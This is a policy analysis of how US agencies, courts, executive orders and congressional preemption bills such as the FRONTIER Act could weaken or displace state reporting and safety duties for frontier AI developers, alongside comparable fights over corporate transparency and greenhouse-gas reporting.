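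The states can reply that an exemption power must leave something substantial of the duty. Congress would have had little reason to write 23 exemptions, most of them relevant to American companies, if the Treasury secretary could exempt every American company. The states can also cite *MCI v. AT&T* (1994). Long-distance telephone companies had a statutory duty to file their rates with the Federal Communications Commission, which could "modify" the requirement. The commission excused every company except AT&T, and the Supreme Court held that this was too fundamental a change to count as a modification. The precedent does not settle the case, because the Treasury's power to exempt is broader than a power to modify, but the Court's reluctance to let an agency cancel a statute's central duty applies to both.

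Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes To The Corporate Transparency Act* notes that, after *Loper Bright*, the court must decide independently whether Congress authorised an exemption of this scope. If the states win, the court could set both rules aside, which would normally bring back the 2022 regulation. But the states sued 19 months after the interim rule, and domestic companies had no duty to report in the meantime. The exempted companies had no reason to sue, and anyone else had to show standing.

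The Act itself has survived so far. In December 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta rejected a claim that it was unconstitutional, and the challengers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The administration opposed that request in August 2026, defending the statute and acknowledging that a future administration could withdraw the exemptions, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*. The duty could therefore return without another vote in Congress.

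The data already collected might not survive. FinCEN plans to delete the exempted companies' records by February 2027, and the states have asked the court to block the deletion while the case proceeds. Companies had borne about 40 percent of the expected first-year costs by the end of 2024, so the deletion would destroy much completed work. A later administration would have to collect the information again from millions of companies, whose owners may doubt that the duty will last. An agency that receives confidential reports from AI developers could do similar damage by deleting its archive, particularly if researchers needed old incident reports to recognise a pattern.

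### Greenhouse-gas reporting: a duty suspended by delay

The EPA has also tried to end another large reporting programme by the ordinary procedure, with a different result so far. Its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers about 8,200 large emitters (Chemnick 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). The programme began with a spending act signed in December 2007, in which Congress briefly instructed the agency to require reports "above appropriate thresholds" and left most of the design to it.

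On 16 September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 categories of source. Some oil and gas operations would stay in the programme, but their duties would be suspended until 2034. Because the EPA asked for comments first, the existing duty stayed in force in the meantime. The agency received more than 50,000 comments, some from businesses that wanted to keep all or part of the programme. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* reports that companies used the data to meet foreign legal requirements and to show customers that their products had low emissions. An AI developer could have similar reasons to support a reporting duty, for instance if it needed the same information for European regulators.

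The EPA had still not finalised the repeal by late October 2026, but had instead twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved it from 31 March to 30 October 2026, which the agency said would give it flexibility while it completed the rulemaking. On 14 October the agency moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027.

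The EPA claimed good cause for making the second postponement without taking comments. According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*, the agency said it needed more time to consider the comments on the repeal and could not get its electronic reporting system ready. Eight days later, two environmental groups challenged the delay in the federal appeals court in Washington.

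Notice and comment has therefore kept the legal duty in place, but it has not kept reports arriving every year. Emitters still have to keep their data because the deadline could arrive, in which case the government will receive the 2025 figures about a year late. A delay of that length is tolerable for an annual emissions inventory, but it would be almost as bad as repeal for an AI incident that officials need to hear about within days.

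Some state programmes would also shrink if the EPA completed the repeal. New Jersey's rules for gas utilities refer to the federal measurement methods without specifying a version, so they could become unworkable if the federal text disappeared. California's rules refer to versions from particular dates, so they would continue to work.

### Commissioners, money and staff

Congress used to protect some regulators from the president by giving their duties to independent commissions. The FTC's five members, for example, serve staggered seven-year terms, and the statute let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A new president therefore had to wait for terms to expire before replacing most of the commission.

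In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. As National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains, the Court held that the Constitution lets the president remove his subordinates at will. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being fired at will, but left an exception for agencies that exercise no executive power.

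An agency that writes binding rules or brings enforcement cases will rarely fit that exception. CBS News reported in *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* that the decision reaches beyond the FTC, although the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Putting an AI reporting duty under an independent federal commission would now do much less to preserve it, because a president could replace commissioners who refused to narrow the duty, and the new majority could begin the rulemaking. The procedural limits would still apply, and judges could still reject an unlawful rule. The decision does not affect state regulators, because it concerns the president's power over federal officials.

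An administration can also control an agency through its budget. Congress arranged for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on annual votes, but the bureau's director has to request the money. In December 2025 a group of state attorneys general sued because the acting director, Russell Vought, was refusing to do so. The Oregon Department of Justice warned in *Attorney General Rayfield Sues Trump Administration to Defend Critical Consumer Protection Efforts* (2025) that the bureau would almost certainly run out of funds in January 2026.

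A reporting duty also needs people to maintain the filing system, answer companies' questions and read what arrives. The EPA cited its unfinished reporting system as a reason to postpone a legal deadline, and a small AI office could have the same problem after losing a few engineers. Frontier developers would then have nowhere to file, even if the statute and regulation had not changed.

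## Can the federal executive override state AI laws?

State officials, whom a president cannot dismiss, enforce the main duties on frontier developers. An administration that objects to those duties therefore has to defeat the state laws in court or persuade the states to drop them. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to attempt both.

### What the order tells officials to do

In the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump gave three reasons for opposing state AI laws. Fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models. And some state laws regulate conduct outside the state. He then gave federal officials these instructions:

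| Section | Instruction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(a) | Commerce makes states with those laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies consider attaching conditions about AI laws to their discretionary grants | No date |
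| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when the federal ban on deception preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers draft legislation for Congress | No date |

None of these instructions requires a state to stop enforcing a law or allows a developer to ignore one, and section 9 requires officials to stay within "applicable law". A developer's duties therefore change only if a court blocks a state law, an agency issues a valid regulation that preempts it, or the state agrees to change it or not enforce it.

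The legislation drafted under section 8 must exempt state laws on certain subjects, including child safety and the state's own use of AI. Bullock pointed out that these exemptions do not apply to the lawsuits or the grant conditions. He also compared the order with a draft leaked in November 2025, which criticised California's SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. The signed version criticises only a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, but Bullock still thought the administration would probably target SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

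The concern about start-ups does not fit those two laws well, because most of their duties apply only to large companies. The administration has a better case against differing state laws that cover any business using AI to screen job applicants or borrowers.

### Does a state AI law burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that it also limits how states can affect that commerce when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. Under this doctrine, states may not favour their own businesses over outsiders without a very strong justification. The frontier safety laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would need an argument other than discrimination.

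The usual test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of just across the border in California. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower, holding that even a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, relied on this test in September 2025. It argued that proposals such as the RAISE Act are unlikely to deliver the large safety benefits claimed for them, so even a moderate burden would be excessive. Developers can add that they train one model for the whole country and cannot cheaply build one for each state, so the strictest state may in effect set the rules nationwide.

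Pork producers made a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Court rejected a general rule against state laws that largely control business elsewhere, and it ruled against the producers. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that voters and their representatives should usually be the ones to weigh the costs and benefits of such policies.

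*Ross* left the *Pike* test in place, however. The justices disagreed about how to apply it, and four of the nine would have let the producers try to prove that the burden was excessive. A challenger could still bring a *Pike* claim against an AI law, but it would need strong evidence of the burden.

For SB 53, that evidence would be hard to find. Developers can comply without building a separate model for California, and every frontier developer had published a safety framework before the law passed. A company that complies in California also meets most of New York's requirements. The Court also noted in *Pike* that Arizona was not regulating safety, a field where the Court has long accepted local rules. Bullock expected the frontier safety laws to survive a challenge on this ground, though he thought the task force might defeat some other state law, such as one that exempted local developers.

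### Existing regulations and free speech

Trump also told the task force to look for state laws that existing federal regulations preempt. It has little to find, because no federal regulation sets safety or disclosure duties for frontier developers. The administration prefers minimal federal rules, which leaves its lawyers few on which to base a preemption argument. Bullock added that companies could already have brought any good preemption claim themselves.

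The First Amendment may give challengers a stronger argument. Under Section 4 of the order, the Commerce Department must identify state laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument against a duty to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, because that assessment involves a good deal of judgement.

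California could answer that SB 53 requires a company to describe safety procedures for its own product, and courts review requirements to state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product much more leniently than other compelled speech. A company can also say in its framework that it considers a risk remote. Even if a challenge to the public documents succeeded, the whistleblower protections would remain, and the state could more easily defend the short, confidential incident reports.

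### How Colorado replaced its law before any ruling

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026. It had filed no lawsuits when Mondaq published *March 2026*, a guide to the order's deadlines, partly because officials expected the Commerce Department to identify targets first. The Justice Department later joined a case a company had started.

On 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over SB 24-205, a 2024 law due to take effect on 30 June. The law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or medical care, to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. It also required impact assessments and extensive disclosures.

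The complaint makes six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI argued that the law would compel speech by making it retrain or constrain its model, Grok, to express Colorado's views on fairness. It also made both kinds of commerce clause argument, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. xAI said that the law applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident and that its costs failed the *Pike* test.

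The Justice Department instead alleged in its press release that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause, which bars states from discriminating by race or sex, among other things. It objected that the law would require companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The court let the department join the case. A win on this argument would not have threatened SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because they do not regulate how models treat different groups.

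On 27 April a magistrate judge recorded that Weiser would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continued. Both sides had asked for this arrangement, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), and the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. xAI agreed not to file its request until Colorado had finished either the regulations under the law or a replacement for it.

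Colorado's legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, within weeks. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, repealing the 2024 law before it took effect. McDermott's *Colorado narrows its AI law* (2026) describes the new law as focused on transparency, consumer rights and targeted duties for automated decision-making.

xAI and the Justice Department thus saw the original law disappear without winning a ruling. It is hard to say how much they contributed to its repeal. Polis had criticised the law himself, and Bullock noted that he had even supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. A task force convened by the governor and the law's original sponsor had each drafted a replacement by late April. The lawsuit probably made a change more urgent, but Colorado politicians had wanted one before xAI sued.

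The case is of limited use against other states' AI laws because Colorado's repeal set no precedent. If a federal court had struck down the law, lawyers could have cited the decision elsewhere. A later Colorado legislature could also pass the old duties again.

### The Minnesota case

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July over a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to someone's picture. The Justice Department filed in support of the company in August, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. The state can seek $500,000 for each violation.

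This time the court did rule, and on 4 September it refused xAI a preliminary injunction, mainly because the company had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's case summary, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling did not settle the main First Amendment question, but it does suggest that federal support cannot make up for a company's delay in suing. A developer that asked for an emergency order against SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, would have to explain why it had waited even longer.

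Neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota case concerned a frontier safety law. Mondaq's guide named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws that Commerce might label onerous. That label could lead to a lawsuit or cost a state some federal money, but developers would still have to comply with the law.

### Can Washington withhold broadband money?

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. According to Bullock, the order put more than $21 billion of the programme's $42.45 billion at stake. This "non-deployment" money pays for things other than building networks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, had already withdrawn its approval for these uses in June 2025. A state could therefore give up an AI law without knowing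 how much money it would receive in return.

The administration argues that conflicting state AI laws hold back applications that need fast internet, which undermines the purpose of the broadband programme. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, because a disclosure duty on AI companies does not affect anyone's ability to lay cable. He and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026), also made the more basic objection that officials have limited power to add their own conditions, because Congress created the programme and decided how to divide the money.

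The Constitution limits even the conditions that Congress can attach to federal funding. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. It said that conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and may not coerce states. The connection between AI safety reports and rural broadband is much weaker than the obvious one between the drinking age and road safety.

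A federal court in Rhode Island applied similar principles in November 2025. The Department of Transportation had required states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. The court found that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. Bullock cautioned the following month that higher courts might not uphold the decision.

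States would also find it harder to sue over broadband money, because the statute that created the programme gives NTIA special protection. Section 1702(o) of title 47 of the U.S. Code exempts its broadband decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which removes one of the three grounds that succeeded in Rhode Island. Section 1702(n) requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they resulted from something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could reply that these limits do not apply when the agency acts entirely outside the statute, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Bullock concluded that no one knew for sure who would win such a suit.

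Section 5(b) of the order goes further. An agency could use it to require a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it received a grant. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have some discretion over more than a quarter of it. If California signed such an agreement, SB 53 would remain law, but the state's attorney general would stop seeking penalties. Employees could still sue under the whistleblower rules.

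The threat to withhold federal money could work even if the states would eventually win in court. A poor rural state may not be able to wait years for the money, while California and New York can more easily do without it, so the threat puts the least pressure on the states whose laws matter most to frontier developers.

### Could the FCC set a national disclosure standard?

An FCC disclosure standard could in theory displace parts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Companies might welcome filing a single report. The commission could also write a standard that requires very little disclosure.

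To override state AI laws, the Federal Communications Commission would first need authority over AI. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that it was looking at whether the Communications Act provides any. That statute covers telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a legal scholar who supports preempting state AI laws, considered the attempt "highly unlikely" to succeed, according to Bullock. Since *Loper Bright*, the commission also cannot expect judges to defer to its reading of the statute. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance.

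The FCC has lost a similar case. In 2017 it repealed federal net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and tried to stop states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court rejected that blanket ban in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). The court reasoned that because the FCC had said it lacked the power to impose such rules on providers, it could not forbid states to impose them. California later enforced its own net neutrality law.

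### The FTC's theory that state laws require deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026, almost four months after Trump's deadline, the commission published a draft of the statement he had asked for, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC believes that AI companies have led users to expect systems that try to give accurate answers. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving them. Ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception. The FTC adds that obeying a state law does not excuse deception, and that federal law preempts a state law to the extent that the two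 conflict.

Its main example is Colorado. News From The States pointed out that the legislature had already repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination that the commission criticised. But the draft also objects to the replacement law, because a developer might still be liable for discriminatory results when customers use its product. The commission suggests this could lead companies to alter their systems' answers. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) warned businesses that even the lighter law therefore faces uncertainty.

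The commission is right that a state could not require companies to deceive consumers in violation of federal law, but it is hard to find a state law that does this. Bullock observed that Colorado's original law banned only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require any output to be false. The commission also accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling users clearly what its system aims to do, so a company that adjusts its model for Colorado and says so openly could obey both laws.

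The commission could instead argue more broadly that such state laws are an obstacle to the purpose of the federal one. Arnold & Porter outlined a possible basis for this argument, which is that state pressure could lead to changes so technical or varied that companies would struggle to explain them. But every state has its own consumer protection law, and Tech Policy Press' *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* notes that Section 5 neither expressly preempts state law nor takes over the whole field. To accept the argument, a judge would have to find that state laws obstruct the federal law in an area where Congress has long let states regulate.

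Opponents also think the draft is unconstitutional. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues in a comment that the commission would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough. It also warns that vague standards would let officials pressure companies informally. The commission would probably reply that it is targeting misleading product claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

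An FTC policy statement cannot preempt state laws. The FTC can also make formal rules, and one from the 1980s that banned certain harsh debt collection methods did displace conflicting state laws. A federal appeals court upheld that rule because the commission had limited its effect on state law to direct conflicts, according to *A view from DC*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trump did not ask for a rule on this occasion. In early September, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported that the commission had not finalised even the statement.

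The theory poses little danger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither requires a model to answer in a particular way. A developer might make its model refuse certain questions about weapons as part of its safety framework, and the FTC could call that steering. But these laws require the developer to publish the framework, which makes it harder for the FTC to claim the steering is secret. The commission might still object that few users read such documents.

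### Pressure on lawmakers

The White House can influence pending state bills without making a legal argument. In February 2026, after a Utah House committee had approved HB 286, the White House sent state lawmakers a one-page memo opposing it. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans, assess risks, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to Roll Call, the memo called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but raised no legal objection.

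A state cannot challenge such a memo in court. The memo's force depends on how much legislators want to stay on good terms with the president, so it is most useful in states his party controls. Even there, legislators may resist. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had publicly criticised the executive order, arguing that Congress should set a national framework and that states should protect their people until it does.

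Elsewhere the order did not stop legislation. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. Six months later, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were regulating AI more than before, although lawmakers had turned from sweeping bills to narrower ones. He attributed this change largely to governors who had vetoed or otherwise blocked the sweeping bills because they considered them too hard on the industry. In December, Jones (2026), writing for a trade association of technology companies, described bipartisan interest in AI legislation in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. These accounts cannot show how many bills legislators dropped or never introduced because of the order.

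### The exception for federal contracts in SB 53

California's SB 53 gives the federal executive another way to override some of the state's requirements. If one of its requirements "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, the developer is excused from that requirement as far as the conflict goes. Without this provision, an agency normally could not cancel a state duty simply by signing a contract.

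The provision has a sensible purpose. Suppose the Defense Department buys a special version of a model under a contract that forbids the developer to reveal certain test results. The developer could leave those results out of its public report without breaking California law. It would still have to publish its safety framework and report on the models it sells to everyone else, because the contract would not prevent either.

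An administration hostile to SB 53 could try to use the provision more widely by putting a term in every AI contract that forbids the company to send any safety information to a state. A developer that disliked the reporting duty might willingly agree. The term would strictly conflict with SB 53, and the provision does not require the government to have a good reason for it. The provision also sets no procedure for notifying California, so state officials might not know why the reports had stopped.

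The executive cannot impose this contract term on a company without a federal contract, and an existing contractor would normally have to agree to the change. The agency also needs legal authority for the terms it demands. Federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's COVID-19 vaccine requirement for contractors in several states because they found it probably exceeded his power over government purchasing. A ban on state safety reports about products the government does not buy could fail for the same reason.

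A court could also read "strictly conflicts" narrowly and excuse a developer only from the disclosure that its contract forbids. Even a valid contract term would suspend the duty only for the company that signed it, and only while the contract lasted. A later administration could remove the term, and California's legislature could amend the provision. Until then, federal officials may be able to suspend parts of SB 53 for a willing company without first winning a lawsuit or asking Congress.

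## What can Congress do to state AI laws?

Congress can override a state AI law by passing a statute, but a president cannot override one by executive order. Congress can regulate frontier developers under its power over interstate commerce because they sell the same models in every state. Under the Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute takes priority over state law.

To preempt state AI laws, Congress must direct its rules at private parties. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalise sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. The Court said that preemption works differently, by placing duties on private parties or giving them a right to be free of certain state rules. A federal law that set duties for AI developers and displaced the states' versions would clearly count as preemption. A law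 that only stopped states from regulating AI would be easier to challenge, though courts might read it as giving developers a right to operate without state rules.

### From a moratorium to a bill with duties

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal duties in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Republican leaders in the House then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. Trump signed his order against state AI laws days later.

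On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework, which was a proposal and changed no law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

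On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which offered federal duties in exchange for preemption. The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

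The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) says it would have preserved general laws and state power over what happens at or after a model's deployment. The frontier laws cover both development and deployment. SB 53, for example, requires a company to explain how it manages risk during development and to report on each model at release. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded only that the clause "could" preempt the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise those laws. The office also named two other California laws that the clause would reach at least in part, on disclosing training data and watermarking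 AI content.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation, according to a release from Trahan's office published by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, which had scrutinised the June clause, supported the new version. The sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July.

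### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers listed above it in this table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
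| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register; send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Retain a federally licensed organisation to assess its safeguards, with a report at least every six months |

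The annual auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 53 contains no such test. The spending thresholds would also cover a company that has spent billions on training but has too little revenue to meet California's threshold.

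The bill's definition of a critical safety incident largely closes the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. It covers loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to the model's weights, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a company might argue that it still controlled a model it could switch off.

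A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary, would run the system. This official would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could be much more specific than SB 53's or could be vague. The official could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the bill does not mention lowering them.

A later administration could use that power to shrink the duty, as the Treasury did with the Corporate Transparency Act, though it would have less freedom than the Treasury had. It would have to take public comments, give at least 180 days' notice and choose the threshold that best captures the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. A judge could review whether a very high threshold meets that standard. But if the increase survived in court, a successor might lack the power to reverse it.

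The US attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation of the transparency and reporting duties, and each day of a violation would count separately. State attorneys general could bring the same suits once they had opted in to receive companies' reports. These duties would have enforcers who do not answer to the president, but federal officials could still obstruct them. States would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, so an official who opposed state enforcement could decline to write them. A state's case would also pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to the developer could sue, agree to a small penalty and probably end the state's case.

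Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on new findings. The company could demand a hearing and challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington. This resembles the kind of statutory process Anthropic asked for after the Commerce Department's June letter led it to disable two models. Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. They could still argue that export-control law lets them send a letter like the one in June for a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign intelligence services.

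### What section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reports, outside audits or disclosures about catastrophic risk. The ban would have no expiry date.

The word "new" makes the clause ambiguous. If it refers to obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive. But if states could not adopt later laws, they would have none to enforce, so the phrase "adopt or enforce" suggests that the clause covers existing laws too. The sponsors intended that result. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. But a judge would start with the words Congress enacted and might give a sponsor's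 summary little weight.

Section 9(b) would also protect more companies than the federal duties cover. It applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that only deploys one, whereas the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. If a smaller model proved capable of catastrophic harm, its developer would have no federal duty to report incidents, and no state could impose one specifically on AI developers. Some frontier developers would also have fewer duties than they do now. For example, California currently requires a safety framework from a company that has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI in three years. The federal duties would not require one from that company.

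The savings clauses in section 9(c) preserve four kinds of state law:

- general laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules on how businesses and individuals deploy or use AI, provided they place no duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release;
- laws protecting minors from harms arising from the use of AI;
- rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

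California could therefore still use its unfair competition law against a developer that deceived customers. It could perhaps refuse to buy AI from companies that did not send it incident reports. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because retaliation against employees falls outside the three areas in section 9(b). Another section would limit state negligence law by making licensed verification organisations immune from most suits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue these organisations only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

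### Trahan's proposed floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that replaces section 9(b) with "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text by 29 November. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosures and audits from companies whose AI systems develop further models largely on their own (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

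Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, which is difficult when a law is stricter on one point and looser on another. New York's RAISE Act, for example, has the same 72-hour reporting deadline as the FRONTIER Act but covers fewer kinds of incident. If courts compared whole laws, one strong provision might keep several weak ones in force. If they compared individual duties, a developer might have to follow federal rules on incidents and state rules on audits. Federal medical privacy rules preserve "more stringent" state laws and set out how to compare them. If Trahan's bill left similar regulations to the Under Secretary, an administration opposed to state laws could try to write a test that few of them would pass.

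### One incident under three kinds of preemption

Suppose Congress enacts a preemption law on 1 July 2027. A large developer then loses control of a frontier model, which injures one person before staff shut it down. No danger remains, so the 24-hour rule for imminent threats to life does not apply. Under SB 53 alone, the developer has 15 days from discovery to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The table compares what the developer would have to do under each kind of preemption, assuming the federal duty is always the one in the FRONTIER Act.

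| What Congress enacts | Report owed to California | Report owed to the federal government | If federal officials stop enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Within 15 days | None | California's duty is unaffected |
| Section 9(b), as its sponsors intended | None | Within 72 hours, once the reporting system exists | State attorneys general who have opted in can sue under the federal law |
| A floor | Probably none under SB 53; a stricter new state law would apply | Within 72 hours, once the reporting system exists | Opted-in states can sue under the federal law, and California can also enforce a stricter law of its own |
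| A three-year ceiling | None until 1 July 2030, then within 15 days | Within 72 hours, once the reporting system exists and for as long as the federal duty lasts | Opted-in states can sue, but California's own duty is suspended until 1 July 2030 |

Section 9(b) would take effect immediately, ending California's duty on 1 July 2027. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days, until 28 December, to create the system for federal reports. If the injury happened in September, the developer might not have to report it to either government. The gap for safety frameworks would last a year, because the federal duty would not begin until July 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready (statement in another release from Trahan's office, on Capitol Releases).

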